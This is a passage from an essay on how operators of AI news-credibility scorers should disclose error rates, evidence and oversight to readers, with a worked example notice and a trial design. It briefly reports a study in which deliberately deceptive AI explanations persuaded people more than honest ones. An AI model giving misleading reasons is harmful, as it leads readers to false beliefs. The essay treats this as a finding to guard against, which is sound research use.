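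The operator's duty is to help readers judge the score, not to make them trust it. O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. A notice that leads people to ignore an unreliable score has therefore worked, even if the operator's surveys show that trust has fallen.

### What counts as telling someone

Putting information on a website is not enough. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) says that merely disclosing data has very little value, citing work by O'Neill, who served on the report's working group. The report requires scientific data to be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable.

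Data are accessible if they are easy to find, and intelligible if they make sense to the people who want to understand or scrutinise them. Different audiences therefore need different versions. Data are assessable if recipients can judge what they are told, including whether it rests on evidence, whether its source is competent and who paid for it. Data are usable if they are in a form that others can reuse, often for a different purpose.

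The standard was written for research data, so "usable" needs adapting for news readers, who want to decide whether to believe an article. The other three criteria apply almost unchanged. "F1 = 0.91" is not intelligible to most readers. "Our AI is highly accurate" is intelligible, but nobody can assess it. "Half of our flags are right" is intelligible and usable, and readers can assess it once the operator publishes the test behind it.

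In her part of the briefing *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), O'Neill argues that judging whether an institution deserves trust means judging its honesty, competence and reliability. For a credibility scorer, test results can help readers judge competence, repeated tests can help them judge reliability, and outside checks of the company's statements can help them judge honesty.

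In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018) separates claims made about a system from claims made by it, a distinction he develops in *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (Spiegelhalter, 2020). A company that says "Half of our flags are right" is making a claim about its scorer, while "A main claim in this article is false" is a claim by the scorer. Either can be trustworthy without the other, because a company can be honest about a poor scorer or exaggerate the quality of a good one.

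Claims about a system and claims made by it need different evidence. For claims about a system, Spiegelhalter proposes four phases of evaluation modelled on drug trials: performance on test cases, comparison with human judgement, controlled trials of the effect on users, and monitoring in routine use. For a claim made by a system, readers should be able to ask which factors decided the conclusion, how confident it is, and whether the case is within the system's competence. If a disclosure covers only claims about the system, readers learn how it performs on average but not whether that average applies to the article they are reading.

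### Four objections

Most people won't read the notice. For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), BritainThinks recruited 36 British people, 32 of whom finished, to discuss algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing over four weeks. Participants wanted every category of information to be public, but expected to look at it only if they had a problem. They also expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them.

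This suggests that a notice can be useful even if few people read it, as long as somebody competent does. Often nobody competent reads it. *Transparent to whom* argues that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience, and an extension with seven users is unlikely to attract one. The operator of such an extension should tell readers that no outsider has checked its figures.

An unread notice can also do harm. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), a paper on disclosing AI use in news production, warns that readers may take the mere presence of a detailed disclosure as proof of openness. The disclosure then risks becoming a dark pattern, a design that works against the people who use it. The remedy is to put the most important facts in a line beside the score, where readers don't have to look for them. Some readers will still miss them, so disclosure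 can't make a bad score acceptable.

The second objection is that publishers will use the details to game the score. How much they could gain depends on what the score is based on. For example, *CRED-1* (2026) is an open dataset that scores news domains from 0 to 1 using a published formula. A site's category, such as "fake" or "reliable", has a weight of 0.50. An outside credibility rating and the number of fact-checked claims have weights of 0.15 each, and popularity and the age of the domain have weights of 0.05 each.

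A hoax site that bought a 20-year-old domain would gain at most 0.05. Buying enough traffic to climb from the millionth most popular site to the thousandth would add 0.025. Moving from "fake" to "reliable" would add 0.50, but the site can't buy that so easily. The formula is therefore fairly safe to publish, and publishing it lets outsiders find faults. For instance, the five weights as printed add up to 0.90, so a site with perfect results could not score 1.

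The scorer used in Schulz and colleagues' study would be much easier to fool. It uses 25 features of the language, including spelling and range of vocabulary, and anyone can now produce a well-spelled hoax with a chatbot. Keeping these features secret would hardly protect the scorer, because fluent writing is an obvious thing to try. If a score stops working once people know what it measures, it probably measures the wrong thing. Operators do have good reason to withhold the articles they will use in the next test, since developers or publishers could tailor their work to those articles.

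A subtler version of the objection concerns the raters. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to the public may end up acting only on reasons the public can follow, which undermines their expertise. O'Neill similarly complains that tick-box measures in medicine lead staff to watch the boxes instead of the patient. A reviewer who senses that a quotation is invented might let it pass because penalising a missing byline is easier to defend. The same pressure could lead developers to choose signals that look sensible in a notice over signals that work. Publishing results puts less of this pressure on raters and developers than demanding a simple public reason for every judgement.

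Third, companies will call their methods trade secrets. The Royal Society accepts that openness has legitimate limits, including the protection of commercial value, but argues for more openness where commercial research could affect the public, as with clinical trials. A drug company can publish trial results without revealing how it manufactures the drug, and an operator can publish error rates, dates, funding and complaints without revealing its code. An independent auditor can inspect the rest in confidence, including the instructions to the language model, where a single line can change which side's outlets the scorer favours. A company with an embarrassing error rate has a commercial reason to hide it, but readers need not accept that secrecy.

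The fourth objection is the most serious because it uses O'Neill's own argument against disclosure. Hospitals give patients consent forms that many can't understand. Their signatures protect the doctor from liability without showing that they learned anything. A notice on a credibility score could work the same way. If the score misled someone, the operator could reply that it had warned them.

Some notices are written for that purpose. A good notice makes claims that could prove false, such as how many flags were right in a test or how quickly an editor answers complaints, so that readers and publishers can hold the operator to them. But a notice to readers can't excuse harm to the exile site, which never accepted any terms.

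### What to disclose, and why

According to the abstract of his Turing Lecture, published by CCIMI, a mathematics institute in Cambridge, Spiegelhalter proposed that people should be able to check an algorithm's basis, its past performance, the reasoning behind its current claim and the uncertainty around that claim. Explaining the reasoning behind an individual score needs separate treatment. The other three, together with O'Neill's concern for honesty and motive, lead to eight items to tell readers.

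Readers need to know that software made the score, because they may otherwise think that someone checked the article. In the first of Schulz and colleagues' two studies, one of the six participants assumed that the platform's staff checked the articles by hand. Another was reminded of verified accounts on social networks by a tick beside the score.

Readers also need to know what the score rates and what it leaves out. Spiegelhalter's team learned this with a "heart age" calculator that 2.9 million people used in three days. Nearly everyone got a heart age above their real age, and many were annoyed that exercise made no difference. The calculator left out exercise because the medical records behind it didn't cover fitness. Readers will similarly misread a credibility score if they think it covers sourcing when it covers only the truth of the main claims.

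Telling readers what evidence a score is based on lets them reject the score for a good reason. One participant in the second study saw that grammar counted towards the 83% score and objected that correct grammar is no evidence of credibility. The objection was fair, and the participant could not have made it without knowing what the score was based on.

Operators should tell readers how often the kind of verdict they are looking at is wrong. Spiegelhalter recalls a computer system for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that was right 64% of the time overall, but less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis and 82% of the time when it diagnosed non-specific pain. The overall figure would have misled a doctor in both cases. Operators of credibility scorers should therefore report how many flags are right and how many unflagged articles are unreliable, as counts out of a stated total.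 Spiegelhalter also reports from research on communicating uncertainty that stating it confidently does not reduce trust in the source, which may reassure operators who fear losing trust by admitting errors.

A score also needs a date, because evidence about a news event changes within hours. It needs a model version too, because an error rate measured on one model may not hold for its replacement. If the operator updates the model but keeps publishing the old error rate, readers may be given a false figure.

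The notice should name who pays for the service and whose work it rates. The Royal Society sees nothing wrong with a conflict of interest as long as people declare it. A reader might reasonably want to know if an operator shares revenue with outlets it scores, as NewsGuard does through its chatbot.

"Human oversight" can mean that an editor checks every flag or that one employee reads complaints once a week. The operator should therefore state when a person looks at a score and what that person can change.

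Finally, readers and publishers need a way to contest a score, and publishers need enough detail to use it. Spiegelhalter describes a British hospital, Addenbrooke's, that just missed a third star in an official rating. Its chief executive blamed delayed discharges and cancelled operations. After working through the rating's rules at length by hand, Spiegelhalter found that the hospital would have got the star if four more of its 417 junior doctors had complied with limits on working hours. If a hospital's management can't work out why it missed a grade, a small newsroom is unlikely to work out why it got a low score when the scoring method is unpublished.

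### What readers ask for and what they use

Schulz and colleagues designed two interfaces for displaying credibility scores. In July 2021, six people aged 16 to 69 tried the first over video calls while thinking aloud. It showed a "trustworthiness" score with several sub-scores for each article. Participants kept asking where the score came from, and most couldn't interpret the scale. One asked whether a 7 for emotionality meant that seven parts of the article were emotional. When the moderator explained that an algorithm had produced the score, participants wanted the screen to make that clear, and one still didn't understand how the system decided.

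The second interface, which the 50 people surveyed that October saw as a static picture, addressed some of these complaints. It showed the label "credible" alongside the percentage, and listed who had developed the concept, who had written the software and who ran the servers. Participants had fewer questions about the scale, but some still didn't know who had made the score, even though the names were on the screen and the survey asked about them directly. Those who did answer most often named the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which was listed under "implementation". The panel's ratings for transparency were slightly negative overall, and some people still wanted a better explanation of how the score was calculated.

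Participants wanted to know the article's author, source and date more than anything about the algorithm. The researchers had removed those details so that people would concentrate on the score. An operator should therefore never let a badge crowd out the byline, outlet or date.

Schulz and colleagues conclude from both studies that people ask for more information than they use. The first half is well supported, but the second relies partly on other research, including eye-tracking studies in which users ignored long explanations. Their own survey couldn't test whether people would open further details, because the help icon in the picture didn't work. The survey does show that some readers overlook names on a screen, which is a reason to keep the first layer short, but not that a second layer is useless.

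Other readers have asked for a similar arrangement. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), detailed labels about AI use in news writing lowered trust, but about two-thirds of the 40 participants still preferred them. Most of those who preferred a one-line label wanted the details available on demand.

### Sorting the items into layers

Spiegelhalter's example of layering is Predict, a tool that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery. It offers five levels of detail, from a one-sentence summary, through graphs, tables and mathematics, to the code. Three levels are enough for a credibility score. The first is a line beside the score, which should contain what could change how a reader interprets it in the next few seconds. The second is one click away and contains what someone needs if they doubt the score or are affected by it. The third is an audit layer that lets outsiders check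 the other two.

| Item | Beside the score | One click away | For auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software made it | "Scored by software" | Operator and type of model | Exact model and instructions, in confidence if necessary |
| What it rates | The quality, in a few words | What it leaves out; when it gives no score | Full definition and guidance for human raters |
| Evidence | Nothing | Text and searches used | Search settings, excluded sites, any weights |
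| Errors | Share of flags that are wrong | Counts for flagged, unflagged and unscored articles; groups with more errors | Past test articles, reference ratings, margins of error |
| Date and version | Date of the score | Version and date of the test | Record of changes, with results for each version |
| Payment and who is rated | Any tie to this outlet | Sources of income; which articles get scores | Full list of ties to rated outlets |
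| Human review | Whether anyone checked this score | When people review scores | Number of reviews and reversals |
| Contesting | A link | Who can complain and when they get an answer | Complaints and outcomes |

Putting the error rate in the first layer differs from what the BritainThinks participants chose. Their first tier contained a description of the algorithm, its purpose and a way to ask questions, while risks came seventh in the second tier. But they were considering algorithms that public bodies would use regardless of the participants' views. A news reader has to decide whether to follow the score, and the error rate is directly relevant to that decision.

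Telling readers how often a score is wrong may not be enough to change what they do. In *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (2023), participants remained confident in an algorithm even when they knew its error rates. However, the experiment had only about 15 people per group, so it could easily have missed an effect.

### A notice for the example scorer

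Suppose a second outlet has now reported the forty arrests, so the example scorer no longer has to withhold a score for the march report. It flags the report as unreliable. The test figures below are for the scorer when it uses its rule for withholding scores, and the breakdown by outlet size is invented for this example. Beside the flag, the reader sees three sentences and two links.

> A main claim in this article may be false. Software made this judgement on 12 November 2026, and nobody has checked it. About half of our flags are wrong, and more than half for small outlets like this one.
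>
> How we score · Report a mistake

The first link opens the full notice.

> **What the flag means.** According to our software, at least one main factual claim in this article is probably false. The software does not rate the writing, the outlet's politics or whether the article names its author and sources.
>
> **What it used.** The software used the article's text, without the outlet's name, and web pages available on 12 November. It had no access to witnesses or unpublished documents.
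>
> **How often it is wrong.** In October 2026, people checked 1,000 articles chosen at random from those our users had opened. The software flagged 72, and 37 of those flags were right. It scored another 728 without flagging them, and 3 of those were unreliable. It gave no score to the other 200, of which 10 were unreliable.
>
> **Small outlets.** For small and local outlets, 4 of 16 flags were right, compared with 33 of 56 for other outlets.
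>
> **When we give no score.** We don't score satire, opinion, languages we haven't tested, or news that only one source has reported. We also give no score when repeated runs disagree. A missing score does not mean that an article is unreliable.
>
> **Version.** We have used version 3.1 since 1 September 2026. All figures are for this version.
>
> **Who pays and whom we rate.** Subscribers pay for this service. We take no money from outlets. We score news articles that our users open, whether or not the publisher has agreed.
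>
> **Who checks.** Nobody reviews a flag before it appears. If someone reports a mistake, an editor reviews the flag and can remove it.
>
> **If we are wrong.** Anyone, including the author and the publisher, can report a mistake. An editor will answer within two working days.
>
> **For auditors.** Our test articles, their ratings and the results for earlier versions are available to download. Auditors can inspect the software's instructions in confidence.

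Many tools would instead print "AI may make mistakes". The two notices support very different conclusions about the march report.

| What the reader wants to know | "AI may make mistakes" | The full notice |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report probably false? | No way to tell | Probably not on the strength of the flag alone, since about one in four flags on small outlets is right |
| Did the missing byline cause the flag? | No way to tell | It shouldn't have, because the score doesn't cover bylines |
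| Has anyone checked? | No way to tell | No |
| Are articles without a flag safe to believe? | No way to tell | Nearly always if the software scored them; less often if it gave no score |
| Can the site object? | No way to tell | Yes, and it should get an answer within two working days |

The vague warning is true of every scorer, whether 5% or 95% of its flags are right, so no test could prove it false. It also lets readers follow their existing inclinations. Someone who distrusts exile media can accept the flag, and a loyal reader can dismiss it as a mistake.

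The full notice also has weaknesses. It covers only 16 flags on small outlets, so the true share of correct flags on those outlets could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. For all 72 flags, the range is about 40% to 63%. The audit layer should include both ranges, and the operator should test more articles from small outlets before relying on the breakdown. But an operator who has to print "more than half of our flags on outlets like this one are wrong" also has a strong reason to improve the scorer, or to stop flagging small outlets until it works better.

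## Explaining the score and testing whether the explanation helps

The notice describes how well the scorer performs in general. Someone who sees a flag on the march report will also want to know why that report got one. The operator could explain the flag with a list of features, a paragraph of reasons or links to evidence. Asking readers whether they liked the explanation reveals very little about whether it helped them.

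### Trust is not the same as good judgement

An explanation helps readers if it leads them to follow the score when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. An explanation can also make readers trust the score more, or the article less, without helping them.

Suppose readers follow 70% of correct flags and 50% of false alarms. A persuasive explanation raises these rates to 85% and 65%. In a survey, readers would report more trust in the score and less trust in flagged articles, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so they are no better at telling correct flags from false alarms. A less persuasive explanation leaves readers following 70% of correct flags but only 35% of false alarms. The gap grows to 35 points, although readers might well report less trust in the score than before.

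Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged claims with the help of a fact-checking AI that was wrong half the time. The correlation between trusting the AI and following its advice was 0.43. (The paper also reports negative correlations within all three groups of participants. Both results can't be right, because average trust hardly differed between the groups.) People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the underlying evidence. This doesn't prove that trust stops people checking, but it gives little support for making trust the goal.

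### A bare score or a list of features

*Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (Horne, Nevo and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing an article-level score. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 654 people read whole political articles, without the outlet's or author's name, and rated the articles' reliability from 1 to 10. One group saw only the text. A second also saw, in bold red, a classifier's estimate of the chance that the article was reliable. A third saw the estimate and the four features that most influenced it, such as emotional tone, with examples highlighted in the article.

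| Average rating | Text only | With score | With score and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable articles | 6.64 | 7.34 | 7.10 |
| Unreliable articles | 5.01 | 4.79 | 3.84 |
| Gap | 1.63 | 2.55 | 3.26 |

The score alone raised readers' ratings of reliable articles, but its small effect on unreliable ones could be due to chance. Readers gave unreliable articles clearly lower ratings only when they also saw the features.

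Without help, people who often share news on social media rated unreliable articles 6.25, while people who never share it rated them 4.5. With the features, those ratings fell to 4.25 and 3.75. The frequent sharers still did worse, but they improved by 2 points and the others by 0.75. Frequent sharers gained the most on unreliable articles, although Horne and colleagues call them an exception to the groups that the AI helped.

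Seeing the bare score may lead people who never read the news to rate reliable articles lower. They rated these articles 6.4 without help and 5.6 with the bare score, while people who read news several times a day went from 6.7 to 7.6. The difference between the groups' responses was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but it is worth checking in a larger trial.

The experiment can't show what happens when a score is wrong, because the classifier judged every article correctly. The researchers had kept only articles on which five experts agreed, and four of those experts co-authored the paper. With every score correct, any display that made readers follow the score more closely would have looked helpful. But a list of features can support a false alarm as easily as a correct warning. If the march report quotes two frightened witnesses, software that looks for emotional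 language will find some to highlight.

In one study, explanations satisfied people's curiosity more consistently than they improved their judgement. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency: Evaluating Explainability in AI-Supported Fact-Checking*, showed 406 crowdworkers and journalists news items with an AI's truthfulness rating. Some saw only the rating, some also saw highlighted passages and a readability grade, and some also saw reasons that experts had written to imitate an ideal system's output. Both kinds of explanation made the system seem clearer and more useful. Median accuracy was highest with the written reasons, but individual results also varied more. About 20% of those who saw only the rating asked for more detail on how the AI had reached it, compared with 10% and 8% of the other two groups.

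The master's thesis *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted decision-making* (Robbemond, 2023) tested credibility scores for short statements with 375 people and found that text and audio explanations worked better than graphics alone. People given explanations also did better than a control group, but the control group had no AI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the scores.

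### Written reasons or the evidence itself

In an experiment by Si and colleagues, wrong explanations from GPT-3.5 left people less accurate than if they had guessed. Another group saw only the ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia, with no verdict.

| | No help | Passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on claims the AI judged correctly | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy on claims the AI judged wrongly | 49% | 54% | 35% |
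| Minutes per claim | not compared | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Readers' judgements were 8 points more accurate with the explanation than with passages when the AI was right, but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. The explanation therefore leads to better judgements overall only if the AI is right more than 19/27 of the time, or about 70%.

The flags in the worked notice fall well short of that, as 37 of 72 were right. At that rate, the figures in the table imply that readers would judge 67% of flagged articles correctly with passages, 62% with written explanations and 55% with no help. On small outlets, where 4 of 16 flags were right, the figures would be 60%, 48% and 52%, so readers would do worse with a written explanation than with no help. These are rough projections from short encyclopedia claims and 16 people per group. The passages also contained all the evidence needed for 82% of the claims,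 far more than anyone could expect on the evening of a march.

Two changes to the explanations reduced over-reliance: showing a case for the claim beside a case against it, and adding the passages to the explanation. But neither made people significantly more accurate overall than showing them the passages alone.

Other experiments suggest that readers struggle with fluent but wrong reasons. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation but no sources, only 17% of people answered correctly.

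*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 participants and 23,840 judgements. Explanations intended to mislead persuaded people more than honest explanations did, and more than misleading verdicts given without reasons. A credibility scorer isn't designed to deceive, but when it wrongly flags an article it will still produce reasons for the flag, and readers have the same difficulty recognizing that those reasons are misleading.

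Warren and colleagues' results look more reassuring. Each participant saw eight claims, each with a verdict from Qwen 2.5, a mid-sized open model, and a percentage showing how certain the model was. Some participants got no reasons, some got reasons for the verdict, and some got reasons for the model's uncertainty. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents, then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

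| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, makes the stronger claim that explanations did not increase over-reliance. The experiment had about 70 people per group, which is too few to establish that. If each person's answers are modestly correlated, the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point decrease to a 14-point increase in the use of wrong verdicts when people are given reasons for the verdict.

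The experiment does support giving readers easy access to the evidence. Participants named evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. But that share was 83% without written reasons and only 55% to 57% with them, so the reasons partly replaced reading the evidence.

News readers will probably check less than the study's participants did. In a pilot, people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, and Warren and colleagues had to change the task to draw attention back to it. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which links to outside sources alongside the answers reduced over-reliance, even though people clicked on them only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that much of this reduction came from the reputation of the linked sources. If so, a link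 to a respected newspaper might make a false alarm more convincing even if the newspaper's article doesn't support it.

An operator should show the relevant sentences with the source's name and date. Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality instead.

### Confidence levels and finer scales

Giving a percentage looks more honest than giving a verdict of "true" or "false", and readers seem to prefer it. In *More Than Just Warnings*, Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025) had 537 Americans rate a health post from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), before and after seeing an AI assistant's verdict. The verdict was either a single word or a percentage, and the reasons given for it were about either the content, such as factual accuracy and style, or the context, such as the source's reputation and the number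 of likes.

People found the percentage more informative and were more willing to use the assistant again. They did not trust it significantly more or change their ratings significantly more. Reasons about content seemed more informative than reasons about context, but the two did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's ratings.

People raised their ratings more for higher percentages when the assistant leaned towards "true", but the percentage made no detectable difference when it leaned towards "false". A post with a 40% chance of being true seems to have lost about as much credibility as one with a 5% chance. A cautiously low score could therefore damage the march report's credibility as much as a confidently low one.

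These results are better evidence of what readers like than of what helps them. Tang and colleagues used a fictional assistant that always agreed with the scientific consensus, and they drew its percentages at random within a range, so a higher percentage was no better supported than a lower one. Many participants found the reasons convincing even though they were generic, such as that the system had checked the claims against scientific databases.

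Warren and colleagues' experiment shows more directly how a confidence figure can mislead. Participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was lower. The researchers chose the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally common at both levels. The percentage therefore shifted people's decisions by 16 points even though it was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Relying more on the high-certainty verdicts would have been reasonable if the percentage had been calibrated.

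Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on each uncertain word.

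| Where uncertainty appeared | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83% | 52% | 31 points |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 31 points |

None of the displays significantly changed the gap. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often overall, and the table shows about the same rise for right and wrong answers.

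People who saw the diagram, however, clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without it, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants felt able to judge the answer from the diagram alone. They were no more accurate, as all four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly. This may be partly because a model's confidence figures are often too high when its answer is wrong. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the design.

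Although medical questions differ from news, a diagram that gives each claim in an article its own percentage could similarly discourage readers from opening a second report. A plain label with a tested error rate is the better choice until someone shows that such a diagram improves readers' judgement.

### When honesty lowers trust

Operators may worry that admitting mistakes will drive readers away. Most of the relevant research concerns news written with AI, not credibility scores. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 40 people first read articles without a label, then articles with either a one-line or a detailed statement about the use of AI. The researchers analysed data from 34 of the participants.

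The detailed statement lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15 but left trust in political ones almost unchanged. The share of participants willing to subscribe was 50% without a statement and 28% with the detailed one, though overall this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants asked to see the source for 31% of articles without a statement, 42% with the one-line statement and 46% with the detailed one. Everyone read the unlabelled articles first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could have contributed to these differences. The analysis left out six people who had missed the statement at least once, so the results describe only readers who noticed it.

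Other studies found similar results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a line saying that ChatGPT had generated an article on universal basic income. The line made the article seem less accurate, but its broader effects were limited. The survey also covered support for the policy and concern about misinformation. In headline experiments reviewed in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, the label "AI-generated" lowered perceived accuracy whether or not the headline was true, and even when a person had written it.

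All of this is about trust in the article, whereas the notice on the march report is about trust in the flag. A reader who trusts the flag less may believe the article more.

If the notice lowers trust in correct and incorrect flags equally, the fall in trust is a correction when most flags are wrong and a harm when most are right, assuming both kinds of error matter equally. Suppose it reduces the share of flags that readers follow by 10 percentage points, whether or not the flags are correct. About 51 of every 100 flags by the example scorer are right, so readers would dismiss about five more correct flags and five more incorrect ones. On small outlets, where only 25 of 100 flags are right, they would dismiss 2.5 more correct flags and 7.5 more incorrect ones. With a scorer whose flags were right 90% of the time, they would dismiss nine more correct flags and one more incorrect one.

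### Telling readers that a label can be wrong

Few experiments have tested a warning about the labelling system itself, and the small one on error rates mentioned earlier settles little.

*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software that looks for flaws in planned experiments, includes a closer design in one of its test cases. Participants imagine a social media platform that automatically labels AI-generated posts. Half of them also learn that the system misses some AI content and wrongly labels some human posts. Everyone then rates the same four posts for accuracy and trustworthiness, and says how willing they would be to share or verify them.

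The labels show who made a post, not whether it is true, but the design would also suit credibility scores. The software also found that the draft, which used two true posts and two false ones, did not score participants' judgements against the right answers. It could have shown that the warning made people more cautious, but not whether it made them more accurate. The suggested remedy was one extra question asking whether each post was true or false.

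### A trial of the worked notice

An operator could test the notice by randomly assigning readers to one of five groups.

| Group | What readers see |
|---|---|
| No flag | The article alone |
| Vague warning | The flag and "AI may make mistakes" |
| Notice | The flag, the three-sentence notice and a link to the full one |
| Notice and passages | The same, with sentences from other reports about the disputed claim |
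| Notice and reasons | The same as the notice group, with a paragraph of reasons by the software |

The trial uses 72 articles from the October test, 37 that the scorer flagged correctly and 35 that it flagged by mistake. Each reader sees one of each kind, in random order, and isn't told which is which. The operator knowingly shows readers wrong flags because there is no other way to find out how they respond to them. The scorer really made these mistakes, so the reasons shown are the ones readers would have seen in normal use. The notice's statement that about half of flags are wrong also stays true in the trial. Using all 72 articles makes it less likely that a few unusual ones decide the result. Warren and colleagues used eight claims, and Villavicencio and colleagues used eight questions.

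After each article, readers say whether its main claim is true. A reader who calls a flagged article's claim false counts as following the flag. Some of these readers would have doubted the article anyway, and the group without flags shows how many. The operator can also ask readers about trust and count clicks on links, but should not treat a rise in either as success.

#### How many readers

The main comparison is between the notice and the vague warning. Suppose readers follow 60% of false alarms with the vague warning, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 50%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding one that exists. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of readers per group, with one judgement each, is then

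n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)²

which is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target. Halving the difference to 5 points would roughly quadruple the number.

Asking each reader about several false alarms reduces the number of readers needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who follows one false alarm is likely to follow the next. If the correlation between a reader's answers is 0.2, as Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their experiment, a trial with four judgements per reader needs 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6, times as many judgements as a trial with one per reader. It therefore needs 390 × 1.6 / 4, or 156, readers per group. But each reader would have to read four wrongly flagged articles and four correctly flagged ones, which is a lot to ask and not much like ordinary reading.

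A larger trial is needed to show that the notice reduces how often readers follow false alarms by more than it reduces how often they follow correct flags. If readers follow 75% of correct flags in both groups, the calculation has four sources of random variation instead of two, and each group needs 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25 + 0.1875 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 680 readers. This assumes that a reader's two answers are independent. Five groups need about 3,400 readers in total.

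Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of 275 recruits, or 30%, for failing screening or attention checks. At that rate, the operator would have to recruit about 4,900 people. It should run the checks before assigning anyone to a group and then keep everyone it assigns, including people who overlook the notice, because real users will overlook it too.

#### Which readers to look at separately

The operator should name a few groups of readers before the test. If it chooses them after seeing the results, it can find some group for which the notice seemed to work. Frequent sharers of news are an obvious choice after the 2019 experiment. So are people who distrust mainstream media, because that experiment also found that trust in mainstream media changed how readers responded to the AI. For the march report, it would be useful to compare readers who know the country with those who don't.

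Detecting a 10-point fall within one of these groups requires 390 members who see the notice and 390 who see the vague warning. If the group makes up a quarter of all readers, an ordinary sample would need 1,560 people in each arm to include that many, so recruiting extra members of the group is cheaper.

#### Debriefing

At the end of their experiment, Tang and colleagues told participants what the scientific consensus was and that the assistant did not exist, gave them contact details and offered them a chance to withdraw. A trial that puts wrong flags on real news should go further. Each reader should see both articles again with the correct judgement and the evidence for it, then say again whether the main claims are true. If many still doubt an accurate report, the debriefing has failed. The operator should test the debriefing on a few dozen people before showing wrong flags to thousands,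 and ask some of the pilot group again a week later.

The trial should leave out stories that readers might act on immediately, such as warnings about medicines, and readers should not be able to share the flagged pages. Publishers also need protection. The operator can ask their permission or replace the outlet's name with that of an invented outlet of the same size and type.

#### A launch rule

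The operator should publish its rule before the first reader takes part. It could replace the vague warning with the notice if all of the following are true:

1. Readers follow fewer false alarms with the notice, and the 95% range for the difference excludes zero.
2. The notice lowers the following of false alarms more than the following of correct flags, and the 95% range for that difference also excludes zero.
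3. No group named in advance follows more false alarms with the notice than with the vague warning.

A notice with passages or written reasons should have to pass the same tests in comparison with the notice alone. Reasons that lead readers to follow more false alarms should be left out, even if readers like them.

A separate rule should compare showing a flag with the notice to showing no flag. Suppose that readers reject 45% of the unreliable articles and 35% of the reliable ones without a flag, and 70% and 50% when a flag appears with the notice. For 100 flags, 51 of them right, readers would reject about 13 more unreliable articles and seven more reliable ones. On small outlets, where 25 flags in 100 are right, they would reject about six more unreliable articles and 11 more reliable ones. If the rule requires flags to prevent more mistakes than they cause, the operator could show flags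 on larger outlets but would have to remove them from the exile site.

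## Presenting the score as an aid to the reader's own judgement

An operator that keeps its flags on larger outlets will probably add a line such as "This is only a guide. You decide." Readers are free to disagree with the flag, but if it sits above the headline, can't be turned off and moves the article down their feed, it strongly influences whether they see the article and how they judge it. A score aids readers' own judgement only if the operator designs the display for that purpose, and five questions help to check this.

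| Question | The score works as an aid if | It works as a verdict if |
|---|---|---|
| Can readers judge first? | They can read the article before they see the score | The score appears above the headline |
| Can they see the evidence? | Sentences from other reports appear with the score | They see only a number or label |
| Can they disagree at no cost? | Reading and sharing work as usual | The platform delays or penalises sharing |
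| Can they turn it off? | One setting hides it for good | It is always on |
| Does it affect ranking or visibility? | The same articles appear in the same order without it | Articles with low scores move down or disappear |

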